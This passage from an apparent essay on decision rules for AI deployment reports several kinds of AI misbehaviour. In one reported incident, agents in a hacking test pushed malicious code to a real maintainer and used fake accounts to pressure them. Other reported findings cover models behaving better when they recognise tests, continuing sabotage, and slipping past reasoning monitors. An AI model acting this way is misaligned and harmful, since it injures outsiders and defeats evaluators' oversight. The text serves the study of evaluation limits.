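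*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) is about generalizing from a test group to the whole population. In one example, a navigation company tries a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test group behaves as the model predicts and the wider population does the opposite. For instance, the drivers in the test might trust a forecast and make it come true, while everyone else avoids the roads it recommends.

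Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their results with records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, 1,816 of them (3%) had changed on at least one recorded characteristic. With 95% confidence, the error of a model retrained on these shifted records would be at most about 0.3 higher in the original population than in the sample. This bound is loose, given that always forecasting a 50% chance gives an error of 0.69. A larger sample would hardly tighten it, because only 0.01 comes from sampling error and the other 0.29 comes from the 3% who changed. Generalising from a test therefore gets harder as the programme affects more of the people in it.

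These bounds concern a model's prediction error and do not measure harm to people without the system. In another simulation, Rodemann and colleagues assume that everyone sent on a training course finds work and that nothing else changes, so trainees cannot take jobs from others.

Spillovers don't change a ranking if they are small compared with the gap between the options. In the running example, restriction beats the status quo by 6.4 points at γ = 2. Each member of group B would have to lose 11 points to competition from group A to close that gap. A learned system differs from a training course mainly in how fast it can spread, since a developer can give the same model to millions of people in a day.

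### Harms that nobody listed

The theory covers only what Dominitz and Manski call "known unknowns", so a harm missing from the list of states does not affect the decision under either rule.

Systems that can act on their own make such harms more likely because they can affect people who never used them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a routine test of models' hacking ability, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents had taken action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The test's design did not prevent this, whether or not anyone at the institute had imagined it. UK AISI's *Investigating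 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

An evaluator who lists only states that affect users would leave the maintainer out. Suppose there are as many outsiders as users, all outsiders are at 60, and the menu contains only the status quo and restriction to group A. At γ = 2, the ee for everyone together is 57.1 under the status quo and 60.4 under restriction, so both rules choose restriction. Adding a state in which any release lowers outsiders to 45 makes both rules choose the status quo. The ee under restriction is 51.7 in that state, so restriction has the lower worst case, and its largest regret is 5.4, compared with 3.3 for the status quo. Maximin switches once outsiders can fall below about 54, and minimax regret once they can fall below about 48.

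The missing state may instead count against the status quo. Suppose the staff who run the existing service might all leave, which would put everyone at 30 without the system and at 50 with it. If the only options were the status quo and full deployment, maximin would then switch to deployment. Leaving out a state is harmless under minimax regret if every option would do equally well in that state, as in the earlier flood example.

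Economists have tried to model this kind of ignorance, which they call unawareness. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that a standard list of states cannot represent someone who has never thought of a possibility, as opposed to someone who is unsure about it. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that people who discover a new possibility should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones, so that a state that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. This helps a Bayesian revise a decision after a surprise, but it does not help anyone anticipate the surprise, and a user of maximin has no probabilities to revise.

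Adding a catch-all state in which something unforeseen goes wrong would require somebody to score each system in that state. If every new system gets the lowest possible score there, maximin will never choose one. If the scores are only mildly bad, the extra state may change nothing.

A small release that the developer can reverse is a better precaution, but it delays the benefits for everyone else and gives only limited assurance. If none of the first 1,000 users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Among ten million users, that would be 30,000 people. A small release also cannot reveal harms that appear only at scale, such as the competition for shifts.

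Drug regulators rely on the same precaution, and it has the same limits. Few of the doctors who prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness had considered that it might damage the fetus. But a drug can act only through the body of someone who takes it, while an AI agent with internet access can reach almost anyone.

### Systems that recognise tests

Evaluators use tests to set a system's worst case, assuming it will behave no worse in real use. By 2025, some frontier models could often distinguish tests from real use when asked, and sometimes mentioned the difference unprompted. Evidence from 2026 suggests that recognizing a test can change how a model behaves.

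peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

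In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. These signs were connected to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness improves or worsens the model's behaviour, or by how much.

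The same difficulty arose in AISI's October 2026 analysis of its July incident. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it would stay within its limits) in only 2% of the simulated exercises. Later Anthropic models raised it far more often and attacked outsiders far less. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment. In a different set of tests, Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI also advises caution in interpreting these results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations.

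A test that the model recognises is like an unanswered survey, because the evaluator does not observe what the model would have done if it had taken the situation to be real. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, the model recognises 430 of them, and it does something harmful in 6 of the other 570. If all 1,000 situations had been real, the rate of harm could have been anywhere from 0.6% to 43.6%. Assuming that the recognised tests were like the others gives 1.1%, but that assumption is in doubt. Running more tests of the same kind would not narrow the range.

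The developer also has to know which tests the model recognised. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned alignment tests during the exercises, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases. The range would be 2 percentage points wide based on what the model mentioned during the exercises, and 45 based on its answers afterwards. The 45% figure may be too high, because the question could have prompted the idea.

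A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it would be in use, if it misbehaves because it thinks everyone involved is fictional. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the exercises, but in 89% it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misconduct in simulations as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, often for reasons that did not support the conclusion. One reason was that the maintainer's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use these assistants.

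Asking a model what it would do cannot replace testing its behavior. In replays of the incident, six of seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs even after the researchers edited its summary of earlier work to include an explicit instruction not to attack.

A small error in the bounds can change the choice. If the only options are the status quo and full deployment, minimax regret at γ = 2 favours deployment when group B's worst outcome is 20. If the tests missed slightly worse behaviour and the true figure is below about 18, it favours the status quo. Maximin favours the status quo at 20 and at any lower figure. Comparisons between two versions of a model are less reliable, because the newer one may score better just by recognising more of the tests.

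Developers can make tests more realistic, and can measure how much a model's behaviour changes when they tell it that it is being tested. Neither step guarantees that the next model will mistake a test for real use. Monitoring the system in use avoids this problem, but any harm it detects falls on real people. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also miss misconduct if the model gives an innocent-sounding justification. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, a monitor at Anthropic would probably not have flagged a similar incident there.

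The most dependable bound is a limit on what the system can do, such as denying it internet access or the power to make payments. The limit holds however the model behaves, as long as the barrier is secure, but the system can no longer do work that requires that access.

A learned system can develop a tendency to behave better when it detects a test, even if nobody intended this. Volkswagen's diesel cars also ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test, but engineers had programmed them to do so.

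### Harms that do not fit one scale

The egalitarian equivalent requires measuring every outcome on a single scale. Lost pay and a delayed diagnosis may be comparable with some effort. It is harder to score a chatbot that assumes every nurse is a woman, a benefits system that treats honest applicants as suspects, or a detention without a fair hearing. Some wrongs may not lower a person's well-being at all, for example if a company unlawfully uses someone's private messages and that person never finds out.

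Putting such harms on one scale means choosing an exchange rate, and the rate can determine the ranking. OpenAI's o4-mini gets 58.5 and GPT-4.1-mini gets 57.9 on the harm-weighted fairness score from Mekky and colleagues. The published results imply that this order reverses if the weight on severe harms falls from 3 to below about 2.5 and the other weights stay the same. The score also depends on how harms are categorized. It counts translation as moderate, but Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that medical translation would be severe.

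Sometimes the evaluator can avoid choosing a rate. If one option is at least as good as another on every scale, it ranks higher whatever the rates are. Otherwise, finding the break-even rate may be enough. Restriction raises the ee above the status quo but denies group B equal access. At γ = 2, an evaluator who counts the loss of equal access as a harm to each member of group B would prefer the status quo only if they valued that loss at more than 11 points. People who disagree about the exact value may still agree on whether it is above or below 11.

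A different approach treats rights as constraints. The decision maker first removes every option that violates a right, and then applies maximin or minimax regret to those that remain, recalculating the regrets for the smaller menu. The result depends on which rights the decision maker recognises:

- If nobody may end up worse off than under the status quo in any state, full deployment and the modified system are both out. Both rules then choose restriction.
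- If nobody may be excluded because of their group, restriction is out. Both rules then choose the modified system at γ = 2.
- If both constraints apply, only the status quo is left.

This approach prevents a large benefit to many people from outweighing a violation of one person's rights. It is difficult to apply under uncertainty, because banning every risk of a violation would rule out almost every option, including the status quo. Limiting each person's risk is workable, but it still allows some violations. If a system has ten million users and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongful detention, about 100 of them will probably be wrongly detained. Choosing that limit over one ten times lower again requires a judgement about how much harm the benefits can justify.

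Another alternative is to release only what every stakeholder accepts. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), each stakeholder scores the options on a private scale and has a minimum standard. Nobody compares one person's scale with another's. The organisation can also mix options, for example by sending 90% of requests to a powerful model and 10% to a safer one. A stakeholder accepts a mix if its average score meets their standard. Here is one of the paper's examples:

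| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum standard | Score of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

None of the three options alone is acceptable to every stakeholder, but all the stakeholders accept a mix of 25% option 1, 60% option 2 and 15% option 3.

The organisation does not know the numbers in the table and can only ask whether a proposal is acceptable. The basic method has four steps:

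1. Propose a mix and ask each stakeholder in turn whether they accept it.
2. When someone rejects it, find out exactly which mixes that person would accept. This involves asking about each option separately, and then about mixes of an option they accept and one they reject, to find where the answer changes. The second stakeholder, for instance, accepts a mix of options 1 and 2 once option 2 makes up at least 62.5%.
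3. Find a new mix that satisfies everyone whose limits are now known, and start again.
4. Stop when everybody accepts, or when the known limits contradict one another.

In the worst case, the number of questions grows with the square of the number of stakeholders. A randomised version needs fewer questions when there are many stakeholders and few options, because it usually has to learn the exact limits of only a small fraction of the stakeholders. Choo and colleagues prove that any method that is always correct needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

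The method can also prove that no acceptable mix exists. Suppose one stakeholder insists that option 1 handle at least 60% of cases and another insists on the same for option 2. No mix can satisfy both, so the organisation should stop searching and redesign the options, perhaps by adding a safer mode. An egalitarian-equivalent score would have ranked the existing options without revealing that each was unacceptable to at least one stakeholder.

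Averages require known probabilities, which the running example lacks. A cautious representative of group B who judged each mix by its worst state and accepted nothing below 40 would reject any mix that included full deployment or the modified system. Requiring unanimity would then give the same result as requiring that nobody end up worse off.

Unanimity also gives a veto to people who do well under the status quo. Suppose a new version would lower group A from 60 to 59 and raise group B from 40 to 55. The ee at γ = 2 would rise from 54.5 to 58.2, but group A would reject the change if its minimum standard is its current level. Stakeholders may also overstate their standards to get a better deal. Somebody also has to decide whom to ask, which is difficult when a system can harm strangers, such as the maintainer in the AISI incident.

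These problems arise for any public policy, including in a hospital or welfare office that uses no AI. If the stakeholders reject every option, the organisation still has to do something while it looks for a better one. It usually keeps the status quo, even though some stakeholders may have rejected that too.
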